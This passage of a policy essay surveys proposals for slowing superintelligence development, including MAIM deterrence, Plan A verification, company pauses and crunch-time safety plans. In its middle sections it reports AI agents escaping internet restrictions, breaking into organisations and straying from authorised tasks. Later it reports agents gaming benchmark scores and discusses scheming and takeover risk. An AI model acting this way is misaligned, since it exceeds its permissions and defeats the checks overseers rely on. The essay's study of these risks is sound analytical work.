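The best-known case of state sabotage against a strategic technology is Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium-enrichment plant. It is widely attributed to the United States and Israel. It shows that a covert cyberattack can delay such a programme without immediately starting a war. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and it went on enriching uranium. The sabotage only postponed an open attack, which came in June 2025, when the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

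Rendall and colleagues note that states have gone to war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. At other times, states have held back. In the early 1960s, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before it could produce a bomb but decided against it, and China tested one in 1964. Some of those officials had expected a nuclear-armed China to be intolerable, but the United States came to tolerate it. The historical record is incomplete because governments try to keep successful sabotage secret.

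Data centres became targets in 2026. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran's military and senior leaders in February, Iran retaliated with missiles and drones (Vogt and Kollars, *Data Center Warfare*, 2026). On 1 March, it deliberately struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a downed drone damaged another in Bahrain, according to *AI Sovereignty* (2026). The damage caused outages across the region.

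These strikes show that large, expensive data centres are vulnerable to cheap long-range drones, and that a state at war will attack them. But they are weak evidence about MAIM, because Iran was retaliating in a war that had already begun, hit commercial sites in a third country, and wasn't trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence. A peacetime Chinese strike on a data centre in Texas, made because of what its owner might soon invent, would be a very different decision.

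### How likely MAIM is, and what might replace it

Delaney breaks the prediction into three steps, assuming the United States is in the lead. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. He gives a 60% chance that China, if it does expect this, will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States will then back down rather than risk a world war. The three probabilities multiply to about 25%.

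The estimate depends heavily on the three guesses, and would be 51% if each were 80% but about 13% if each were 50%. It also leaves out the case in which MAIM works best, where the threat alone persuades the United States not to race. China would then never have to attack, and Delaney's second step would fail.

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives some reason to doubt the first step. It found that AGI was moving up China's list of priorities but did not guide its AI community as it does Silicon Valley. The report also argues that a country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, and might fail. China could decide that stealing or copying an American system is safer than attacking it. CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to do the same if China gets there first.

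The same report recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene to stop a Chinese AGI. The recommendation supports Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that strategists would come to take sabotage seriously. But it also suggests that the US government had not decided these questions by August 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that deterrence was already working.

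Two of MAIM's early critics at RAND have since proposed alternatives. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to make the American AI industry tough enough to survive an attack. Their proposal is inspired by the steps that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, when both sides protected their weapons so that neither could gain by striking first.

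Resilience would reduce the temptation to attack American data centres, but it wouldn't reassure a Chinese leader who fears what they might produce. He might even see the new defences as preparation for a breakout and decide to act before they were finished. A government also can't fully pursue both strategies, since its largest AI projects would have to stay exposed under MAIM but be protected under Rideout.

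## Proposals to slow down by agreement: AI 2040 and the calls for pacing

Rival states could also agree to develop AI more slowly instead of threatening each other's data centres. Until recently, few people outside groups such as MIRI called for this. In 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to prepare for it, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the idea. By the end of November, no government or company had agreed to a shared limit on the speed of AI development.

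### From a dropped pledge to company pauses

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor, according to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

A company that stops alone can lose its lead to a rival that builds the same technology anyway. Anthropic gave up its pledge for this reason, but it is also the best reason to seek an agreement, because if all the companies stopped together, they would keep their relative positions.

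OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training that summer, after losing control of some of their own agents. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, the Anadolu Agency reported in July. The same month, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI then stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and suspended riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

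In September an OpenAI agent got around its internet restrictions during training. OpenAI stopped that run and paused all other training and tool use by its most capable models until it had better safeguards, according to the Press Trust of India. The company also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests, the Wall Street Journal reported. By late November OpenAI had released a later version, Astra 6.2.

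These pauses show that a leading company can stop important work for weeks without collapsing. But each company decided for itself what to stop and when to resume, and its rivals did not have to stop too.

### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for a joint slowdown is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published on 9 July. Its main scenario, Plan A, is a recommendation, though the authors also try to predict what would follow if governments adopted it. In their announcement of *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) say that government action in the scenario delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

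In AI 2040, the United States and China make a deal in 2029. They declare how much computing power they have, and the whole world temporarily stops training new models while people keep using existing ones. Training resumes in January 2030 under joint rules. For much of the following decade, governments hold AI near the level of the best human experts while researchers work on alignment.

Under the plan, all AI research becomes public, so dozens of companies can catch up with the leaders. Companies must publish their algorithms and give others access to their models, but they keep the weights secret. An unofficial *Executive summary* of the plan quotes two reasons for keeping them secret: a hidden project could use stolen or published weights to start its own intelligence explosion, and anyone can easily remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded.

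Publication is meant to prevent secret leads and to let outsiders check how companies train their models. Such checks would make it harder, for example, to give a model a hidden loyalty to the company's chief executive. Publication also reduces the profit from a new algorithm, because competitors can use it straight away. The AI Futures Project sees this as an advantage, since it wants algorithms to improve slowly.

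China is behind, so it has a reason to accept a deal that would bring it level with the United States. The United States, however, would have to let its main rival catch up and make its most valuable companies give away their trade secrets. The AI Futures Project expects those companies to oppose the plan strongly.

*AI 2040* compares Plan A with four alternatives. In Plan B the United States holds China back by sabotage, and in Plan C it uses up its lead to do safety work. Plan D is a race to superintelligence, and Plan S is a halt.

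### Looking for hidden chips

Scott Alexander explains the inspections in *Introducing Plan A*. The few companies that can design or manufacture advanced AI chips are all in the United States, China or countries that depend heavily on one of those two. Auditors from both sides would watch the factories, which could sell only to licensed buyers. Governments would trace existing chips through sales records and look for data centres that use enormous amounts of power. The AI Futures Project estimates that governments would find 98.5% of the chips. Each country would then move its chips to approved sites that the other could inspect.

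Inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing. One method is to rerun a random sample of a data centre's logged work on trusted computers and compare the results. If one logged job in a hundred were false, checking 300 jobs would catch at least one false entry about 95% of the time. The comparison is difficult because the same model can give slightly different outputs when it runs the same job twice. The check also can't detect a computer that keeps no log, which is why tracing the chips matters. Alexander thinks the monitoring technology would take one to two years to get ready.

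China might still hide the remaining 1.5% of its chips and train a military AI on them. The scenario assumes that the world has the equivalent of about 200 million H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) by the start of 2029, and that about half of them are used for AI research. It also assumes that a hidden project has 500,000, which would give it 1/200 of the computing power that open research had before the deal.

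Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, estimates that ten times less computing power makes an intelligence explosion about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. If that holds for each further factor of ten, a hidden project with 200 times less computing power would be about 60 times slower. In the scenario, going from AI that outperforms top experts to superintelligence would take two months at full speed, so the hidden project would need about ten years. Using the ends of Larsen's interval instead gives a range of three to twenty years. Three years would be far too short for this plan. Larsen says his team had differing intuitions about covert projects.

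This is one reason Plan A doesn't go even more slowly. Another is that treaties end. The START nuclear treaties lasted about thirty years, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran fell apart much sooner. Better chips and algorithms would also eventually let people train dangerous AI on equipment small enough to hide anywhere.

### Computers that both sides could destroy

Plan A lets companies build many new data centres while holding back new algorithms. This helps guard against cheating, because a hidden project could immediately use a published algorithm but not somebody else's data centre. However, if the deal collapsed, both countries would have far more computing power than before and could turn it to AI research at once, a danger Tom Davidson calls "dry tinder".

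The AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia. If the deal ended, the United States and Canada would move to seize the Chinese sites, and China would destroy its chips to keep them out of American hands. The United States would likewise destroy its chips in Mongolia if China moved to seize them. The name recalls MAIM, but under this proposal both countries agree in advance to make their own computers vulnerable.

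In the few hours when this mattered, a government might hesitate to destroy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of equipment while it still hoped to rescue the deal. The host could also secretly prepare to disable the demolition charges, and if it succeeded, it would have both countries' chips. Nobody would start this process over a late inspection report, so governments would need milder penalties for most violations.

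Larsen concedes, in a supplement on the plan's assumptions, that building the extra data centres makes sense only if fast scaling has big advantages, inspectors can reliably verify what the data centres do, and the destruction would work. If Davidson is right to doubt the last condition, it would be safer to limit the number of chips and let research on algorithms continue. Larsen thinks this version would also be easier to enforce. But it would slow useful applications of AI too, because they run on the same chips.

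### Stopping altogether

In November 2025, researchers at MIRI had published a draft agreement that would go further. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and ban research that brought superintelligence closer. The restrictions would last until people could build superintelligence safely. The researchers admitted that the world would lose some benefits of AI, that the United States would give up its lead and that inspections might leak secrets. They also saw a risk of authoritarian abuse, though they thought this risk was smaller than on the current path.

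Plan S is similar. The AI Futures Project treats it as a serious rival to Plan A, and one of the authors wrote in the LessWrong discussion of *AI 2040* that it "might even be better". The choice depends mainly on how long a deal would last and how much researchers could learn about alignment from more capable AI. Using the time to build better models carefully makes sense if the deal would probably collapse within ten years and those models would help researchers align later ones. Stopping is better if the deal could last fifty years, or if each more capable model is itself a serious danger.

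People also disagree about how to use the extra time. One participant in the discussion wanted to make people more intelligent, so that wiser successors could decide what to build. An AI Futures Project author replied that raising the whole world's intelligence would almost certainly take more than thirty years.

Another participant objected that Plan A leaves researchers free to publish. If somebody found an algorithm that could produce superintelligence on modest hardware, as Byrnes expects, controlling large data centres would no longer help. The participant would restrict the spread of research and let Chinese and American officials watch each other's laboratories. But both governments would then know about any such algorithm, and either could secretly run it. Secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to judge whether an AI was safe. The objection is serious, but restricting research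 only delays the problem unless somebody uses the delay to solve alignment.

### The letter, the essay and the threshold

Other proposals involve much smaller first steps. The employees' letter of July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", urged the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories argued that companies were close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that governments should have the option of slowing it, but they weren't asking anyone to slow down yet.

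Amodei proposed three steps in his essay of 12 September. Companies would first let outside evaluators work inside them with the same access as employees, then the industry would coordinate on the pace of progress, and finally governments would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Altman promised that OpenAI would match that commitment.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, found some support for the letter's claim about automation but thought the dangers were hard to measure. It noted that the letter gave no specific justification for any of its claims. It also found "pacing" too vague to guide policy, so it suggested making the slowdown conditional. The government would specify which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move chips and staff from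 that research to safety work, or to making existing AI more widely useful.

For example, a government might set the threshold at AI making a company's research five times as fast, in which case a company at four times would carry on as before. Progress could therefore still be much faster than it is now, as IFP says explicitly. The policy would offer little to people who think today's pace is already too fast, but those who doubt that such a speed-up will ever happen could support it while giving up almost nothing. It requires more precise measurements than METR could make at Anthropic.

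IFP's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes measures meant to be worthwhile even if the risks turn out to be small. They include at least $84 million a year for the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a data centre built so that outsiders can verify what it does, and a standard for protecting model weights from theft. The paper also discusses the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including those involving models they use only internally.

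IFP also wants tighter controls on chips for China, to give the United States more time and a stronger position in negotiations. If the AI Futures Project has judged China's motives correctly, a larger American lead would make a deal more attractive to China. But it would also give the United States more to lose by agreeing, and Chinese officials might doubt that the country restricting their chips really wanted parity.

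| Proposal | Who must agree | What it limits | Who checks | What ends the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project's Plan A | The US and China, then other countries | AI beyond top human experts | Both governments, and the public through open research | Confidence in alignment, or collapse of the deal |
| Employees' letter | The US government, then others | Nothing yet | To be developed | Not specified |
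| Amodei's essay | Companies, then governments | The pace of frontier development | Evaluators inside companies | Not fixed in the commitments so far |
| IFP's thresholds | The US government, later others | The riskiest automated research | Government experts, with new verification tools | Research that makes further automation safe |
| MIRI's draft | A coalition led by the US and China | Large training runs and dangerous research | Inspectors who track chips and their use | A safe way to build superintelligence |

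### Evaluators and summits

Embedded evaluators are the part of Amodei's plan that has gone furthest. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that METR staff had begun to receive employee-like access. Six of them have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, though not to customer data or the design of the models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

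Gyges (2026) had already argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives them. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, but those supervisors have legal backing. The terms announced in October address some of the concerns about censorship but none of those about METR's lack of power. METR could publicly report that Anthropic had broken a pacing agreement, which would be valuable, but it couldn't make the company stop.

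Governments have moved more slowly. In September the United States and China agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese government called them an "AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

On 10 November the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control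 of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this.

None of this limits the speed of AI development. At the same summit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. Still, shared testing methods and a channel for reporting incidents would be useful to negotiators if the two governments ever wanted a limit.

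Pressure at home was growing too. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, who helped propose MAIM, wrote that it was hard to imagine humans keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than themselves. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, shared his essay and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development before 2027.

### The case against slowing down

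Trump avoids new guardrails mainly because he wants to preserve American leadership. This objection is strongest against Plan A, which would require the United States to share its lead. A government that thinks superintelligence can be controlled, and that China would misuse it, would be giving up a great deal in exchange for a promise. Katzke and Futerman's argument that winning the race would endanger the winner too won't persuade such a government.

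Delay also means more deaths if AI would have found cures sooner. IFP takes this seriously and wants any slowdown not to hinder the spread of existing AI. In *AI 2040*, world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, doubling roughly every 16 months, and a "Citizen's Dividend" supports people as unemployment rises. Kokotajlo told Semafor that "we're not exactly de-growthers". That growth is a forecast, though, and someone who expects AI to spread as slowly as electricity did shouldn't count on it to make up for the delay.

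Mark Zuckerberg suggested in September that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, and said Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat. A company can deal with a faulty model by delaying it, but that doesn't help when the danger comes from a rival that won't wait. Anthropic's dropped pledge shows how competition weakens a company's willingness to stop. Nvidia's Jensen Huang also opposed Amodei's call, and a limit on chips would hurt his company more than almost any other.

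Opponents also worry about the power that regulators would gain. Under Plan A, chip factories, buyers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares this to the regulation of eggs or milk. The comparison is reasonable for companies that buy thousands of chips. But AI, unlike food, could be used to take over a country, and officials who decide which AI may exist would have far more influence than food inspectors. IFP's criteria include the danger of misuse, such as rules that concentrate power in a few companies. Plan A would weaken those companies by making them share their research, but it would also give two governments control over nearly all the world's AI chips.

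### What the scenario can and can't test

The AI Futures Project defends its method as "scenario scrutiny", the idea that trying to write a detailed, plausible story in which a policy succeeds can reveal steps that don't work. For example, a shorter proposal could have said only that both sides would make the deal reversible. The scenario has to explain how, and its use of data centres in Canada and Mongolia gave Davidson something specific to criticise. Larsen wants people to write rival plans in the same detail, including one for an international project modelled on the physics laboratory CERN.

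A scenario can't show that anyone would choose the plan. Alexander says that the United States acts wisely in the scenario by "narrative fiat", while China and other countries behave as they naturally would. Semafor wrote that the plan read a bit like a fairy tale in which leaders suddenly put politics and greed aside. A reader of the announcement pointed out that the US government never takes over the AI companies, although it would have strong political reasons to. He doubted that a president who believed in superintelligence would leave it in private hands. A takeover would complicate the deal, because public research is much harder to arrange if the Pentagon owns the most advanced laboratory.

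The scenario's dates have also become a problem, because the two countries sign in 2029, but four months after the scenario's publication Lifland, Halstead and colleagues thought a superhuman AI researcher was likely in 2027. If Alexander is right about the monitoring technology, a government that began work on it in January 2027 would have it between January 2028 and January 2029.

Some checks could be ready sooner. Larsen hopes to see more work on refitting data centres so that they can run existing models but not train new ones, and some of this work has already begun. One approach restricts the flow of data between groups of chips, because large training runs need much more of it than answering users' questions does. Inspectors can more easily confirm that nobody is training at all than judge whether a new model stays just below the level of top experts. So if time is short, governments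 would do better to agree on a temporary halt first and negotiate the terms for resuming during the halt.

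## Planning for crunch time: what to prepare when little time may remain

If governments don't agree on a halt in time, companies, charities and researchers will face the automation of AI research with whatever they have prepared. From early 2025, several writers assumed this automation would come quickly and asked what people could prepare beforehand. Most of their plans depend on using AI for safety research before it becomes too dangerous to use.

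### Two plans for an AI company

Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), he imagined an AI company telling him that it would build AGI by 2027 and would follow his plan if doing so delayed it by no more than three months. He assumed that nobody would stop racing, that governments would adopt no major treaty or law, and that safety researchers would improve their existing tools without making a breakthrough.

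He thought such a company had to do at least two things. It had to secure its model weights by the time an AI could replace a top researcher, because a company's safeguards don't protect anyone from a stolen copy. It also had to ensure that the first AI to make research about ten times as fast was not successfully "scheming", meaning covertly pursuing its own goals while appearing to cooperate. The company could then use that AI to do, say, a century's worth of safety research in under a year and apply the results to the next system.

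His top priorities are security, better tests, closer monitoring, research on how scheming develops, and keeping a model's step-by-step reasoning in words that people can read. He would accept double the running cost for readable reasoning in ordinary uses and up to five times the cost in high-stakes ones. He puts fundamental research on understanding AI systems in a second tier, because two or three years is too little time to count on it. He compares the plan to putting brakes on a car before anyone has thought about seatbelts.

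Hobbhahn lists many of the plan's weaknesses himself. A company that won't wait more than three months may not pay double for readable reasoning either. The plan also combines safeguards without evidence that they fail in different situations. Three safeguards that each miss one dangerous action in ten would together miss only one in a thousand if their misses were unrelated, but one in ten if they all missed the same actions. A commenter added that the plan leaves out governments, so nobody prepares officials to respond well if they get involved.

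Joshua Clymer's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025) sets out a plan for "Magma", an imaginary company close to the frontier whose only aim is to prevent a takeover by AI or by a small group of people. Clymer assumed that AI could automate AI research within three years and might become vastly superhuman a year later. The plan could end in three ways. Magma might hand its research over to AI systems at least as trustworthy and wise as its staff, or join a long coordinated pause, which Clymer would prefer. If it could do neither, it could slow down alone and let its rivals overtake it.

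Until AI makes software research about three times as fast, Clymer wants Magma to build more capable AI as quickly as it can, losing no more than about 5% of its speed to safety work. He argues that systems before that point pose little extreme risk, that slowing down wouldn't slow anyone else, and that better models bring money and influence. Magma would spend most of its safety budget preparing for the future by warning people, getting ready to use AI for safety research, and starting on security measures that take years to develop.

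Clymer is much less sure what Magma should do after that point. He favors a coordinated pause if one seems possible. Otherwise, he tentatively suggests that Magma continue if it is among the leaders, and slow down alone if it is falling too far behind to matter later.

The change of course is the weakest step. Clymer guessed that tripling the pace of software research would make overall AI progress about 1.5 times as fast. METR's findings imply an overall speedup of about 1.7 times for Anthropic by autumn 2026. If Clymer's guess is right, a company in Anthropic's position may already have passed the point where it should stop going as fast as it can, though METR's estimate is too uncertain to be sure. A company that has raced for years will also have investors and staff who expect it to keep racing.

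### How much research fits into the time

Clymer bases the case for preparing to use AI on a calculation. If AI makes safety research ten times as fast for eight months, people get 80 months' worth of research, or more than six years. But the total falls quickly if AI can't speed up all the work. Suppose people must do a fifth of it at their old pace while AI does the rest ten times as fast. Research overall is then about 3.6 times as fast, and the eight months produce less than two and a half years' worth.

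Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, graded plans by how much political will they require. The last column of this table applies Clymer's tenfold speed-up to Greenblatt's figures:

| Plan | Who provides the time | Time for safety work | Research at ten times the human pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many governments, through strong cooperation | About 10 years | About 100 years' worth |
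| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | 10 to 30 years' worth |
| C | The leading AI company, by using up its lead | 2 to 9 months | 20 months' to 7.5 years' worth |

In Plan D, a small team inside a company has to reduce the risk with limited computing power and very little support. Greenblatt also describes a Plan E, for even less political will. (*AI 2040* uses the same letters for a somewhat different list.)

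Plan A provides the most time, but it depends on an agreement no government has yet made. Plan C depends on the leading company being ahead of its rivals. By 2026 several companies were competing at the frontier, so the leader might not have had a lead of nine months, or even two. Plan C also ends with the company handing over to AI in a hurry, perhaps before anyone has checked it properly. A safety team can't choose how much political will there is, so it makes sense to prepare for Plan D while campaigning for something better.

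### Turning AI to safety work before it is dangerous

In *AI for AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) explains why so many plans include this bet by describing two feedback loops. In one, AI helps build more capable AI. In the other, AI that people can use safely helps them make the next system safe, judge how risky it is and hold back development when necessary. If companies use AI labour mainly for the first loop, they will soon have systems that nobody can control.

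The second loop covers more than alignment research. AI could find and fix weaknesses in the world's software before a rogue system exploits them, forecast the risks of a new model, or help governments design an agreement they can verify. An AI might be good enough for some of these jobs before it can do useful alignment research.

Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot", a stage at which AI can improve safety enormously but can't yet disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. His plan is to reach that stage, stay there as long as possible, and get a great deal of good safety work out of the AI. If people can manage only a limited delay, he would rather they used it then, because an earlier pause would give them less help from AI and a later one would mean working with systems that might be able to take over.

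Staying in the sweet spot is the hardest part, because the same AI could also speed up research into more capable AI, and its owner would give up a possible advantage over rivals with every month of restraint. Carlsmith admits that the sweet spot may be brief or may not exist, and that people are right to distrust anyone who promises to race now and slow down at the last moment. He also points out that restraint may get easier with practice. If so, people who save all their delay for the best moment may not know how to use the delay when that moment comes.

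Some people reject the bet. As Carlsmith understands MIRI's leaders, they think AI will be unhelpful or unsafe for this work until people have made radical progress on alignment themselves, perhaps after finding ways to enhance human intelligence. That would take a long pause. Carlsmith replies that such a pause is hard to achieve, and that it would be foolish to give up the most powerful tool available without first seriously trying to use it. His reply is good while a long pause looks unlikely, but it would be weaker if governments were willing to stop for decades.

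Even complete success on alignment would leave other problems. For example, an AI that does what its owner wants won't prevent a coup if the owner is planning one. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill expect very rapid technological development even if AI can't improve its own software, computing power stops growing and algorithms improve more slowly. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which MacAskill wrote with Mia Taylor, lists dangers people would face even without an AI takeover, including engineered pandemics, war between great powers, a coup by a handful of people, and hasty decisions that permanently lock in society's values.

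The weakest step in this argument is the one from research to working technology. Delays like those from drug trials in Narayanan and Kapoor's example would give people time to prepare for some new dangers, but much less warning of a coup that relied on software.

### What automated researchers have done

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report the best direct test of the bet so far in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten known faults in small open models, including deception, seeking power, flattering users by agreeing with their mistakes, and being tricked into helping with something harmful.

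For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, used it to train the model for about half an hour on one chip and received scores on three to five benchmarks. It could then see what the other agents had tried and propose something better. The agents could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model. The overall score was a geometric mean, so a method that failed to make progress on even one benchmark scored zero overall. Chen and colleagues also disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

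For all ten faults, the agents' top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and mostly appeared in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

Twenty-eight people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. At about $4 an hour per agent, a team of five cost roughly $130 in model fees, compared with up to $1,200 for one person's eight hours. The agents' fees don't include the chips they used for experiments.

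The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people could not test and revise their ideas, while each of the agents' winning methods was the best of roughly 150, so some of their scores were probably lucky. A fairer test would give researchers the same chips and the same two days. The result is still useful to planners because companies could run many such agents at once but have few experienced safety researchers.

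In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours working on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The resulting model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the finished Opus 4.8, which had been through all of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 used only about 2,400 training examples, but it had been optimising for that audit, so the score probably overstates how well it did. Chen and colleagues warn that the result covers only the ten faults.

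The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting the same method, hoping to get a better score by luck. None of the methods reported in the paper came from these attempts. But these agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, so the low rate is weak evidence about an AI that tries hard to hide its cheating.

The study doesn't test the harder parts of the bet. An agent can't work towards a good score on a fault that nobody has discovered or learned to measure. Some faults may appear only after an AI has worked alone for days. Each experiment would then take days instead of half an hour, and safety research might fall behind capabilities research. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvements would survive a lot of further training on other tasks.

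### Research that is hard to check

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that people can't yet safely delegate the most important safety research to AI. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that even if the AIs doing this research aren't scheming, they might convince a company that a dangerous system is safe.

At some point the company has to estimate how likely its next model is to be scheming. It can't find out by giving the model a chance to do serious harm, so it must rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty, and judge what that evidence implies. Experts often disagree about such judgements and can all be wrong. An AI trained on their approval will tend to make the mistakes they don't notice.

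The company also has to combine many results that may share the same flaw. Suppose it starts with even odds that a model is scheming, and each of ten reassuring studies halves those odds. If the studies are independent, the chance that the model is scheming drops to about 0.1%. If all ten rest on one assumption, so that together they count as a single study, the chance is still 33%. Using AIs as researchers makes this problem worse, because copies of one model have the same training and blind spots, and they can produce far more studies than people have time to read.

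Human researchers also make this kind of mistake. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that physicists had decades to correct their mistake, while a company that wrongly declares a superintelligence safe may not get a second chance.

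One reply is that a company can delegate the work in stages. Chen and colleagues propose having people choose how to measure a fault, AI agents find promising fixes, and people then refine those fixes. Clymer's standard for a complete handover is that the AI be at least as trustworthy and capable as the people it replaces. If experts also judge this evidence badly, keeping them in charge doesn't remove the danger.

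These replies justify using AI for a lot of safety work now, but they don't answer the objection to a full handover. Someone must decide whether the AI has met Clymer's standard, and nobody knows how to check that judgement. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that researchers could train AI on tasks people can grade and work out when the skill carries over to tasks they can't, or break hard judgements into easier ones. Until one of these approaches is ready, people will have to make the hardest judgements themselves, so the lower estimate of two and a half years' research in eight months may be more realistic than six years.

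AI companies also have more reason to build AI that writes code than AI that reasons well about strategy. Center on Long-Term Risk's *2025 Plans* cites this neglect of strategic reasoning as a reason to develop AI research assistants for conceptual work.

### Which future to plan for

People often argue that short timelines deserve priority even if they aren't the most likely, because fewer people are preparing for them and an AI takeover is more likely if AI arrives suddenly. Forethought uses "leverage" to mean the expected effect of work if a particular timeline is correct. In January 2026, Taylor and MacAskill argued that leverage isn't obviously highest for short timelines.

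One analysis compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It estimates that the effective altruism community has grown by 10–25% a year. At that rate, the community would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027. Researchers would also understand the problem better with more time, though governments and other funders might be doing much of the work by then.

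The value of preventing a takeover also depends on how good the future would be without one. Taylor and MacAskill estimated that it would be 30–50% better if automation came in 2035 than if it came in 2027, mainly because a very fast transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. Their estimates were lower for 2045 than for 2035, largely because they expected authoritarian governments, especially China's, to have more influence by then. On these numbers, reducing takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case would do as much good as reducing it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

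They thought that experienced researchers and policy specialists who could start at once might well manage this. Funders probably couldn't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in two years. For people trying to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, they tentatively favoured even longer timelines.

Taylor and MacAskill have little confidence in the numbers and say they might have ranked the short timeline highest if they had made the estimates on another day. Their comparison also leaves out how likely each timeline is. If the researcher thinks 2027 is twice as likely as 2035, she needs to reduce the risk by only about 0.75 points in the 2027 case, even with the higher of the two thresholds. The forecast Lifland and colleagues made that November therefore strengthened the case for urgent work and was consistent with the argument about leverage.

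An invented example shows how probability and leverage combine. A charity can fund an urgent project, such as protecting model weights, or build up the field by training new researchers. The urgent project is worth 5 if time is short and 1 if it is long. Field-building is worth 0.5 if time is short and 4 if it is long. If p is the chance that time is short, the expected values are:

Urgent project: 5p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 4p

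Field-building: 0.5p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 3.5p

The two are equal when p is 40%, and the urgent project is better when p is higher. If its staff could move to other useful work when time turned out to be long, raising its value in that case from 1 to 2, the urgent project would be better whenever p was above about 31%.

So far, the best choice is to put all the money into one option, except at exactly 40%. That changes if each extra dollar does less good than the one before. Suppose the value of each option grows with the square root of its share of the budget, so that a quarter of the money achieves half as much as all of it would:

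| Chance that time is short | Best choice without diminishing returns | Best share for the urgent project with them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | All field-building | 13% |
| 30% | All field-building | 36% |
| 40% | Either | 50% |
| 50% | All urgent | 64% |
| 70% | All urgent | 86% |

When the chance that time is short passes 40%, only some of the money now moves to urgent work. A charity should also look at what everyone else is funding. If that chance is 50% but other funders already put 90% of the money into urgent work, the next dollar does more than twice as much good in field-building as in urgent work. A single funder can specialise while the field as a whole keeps a mixed portfolio.

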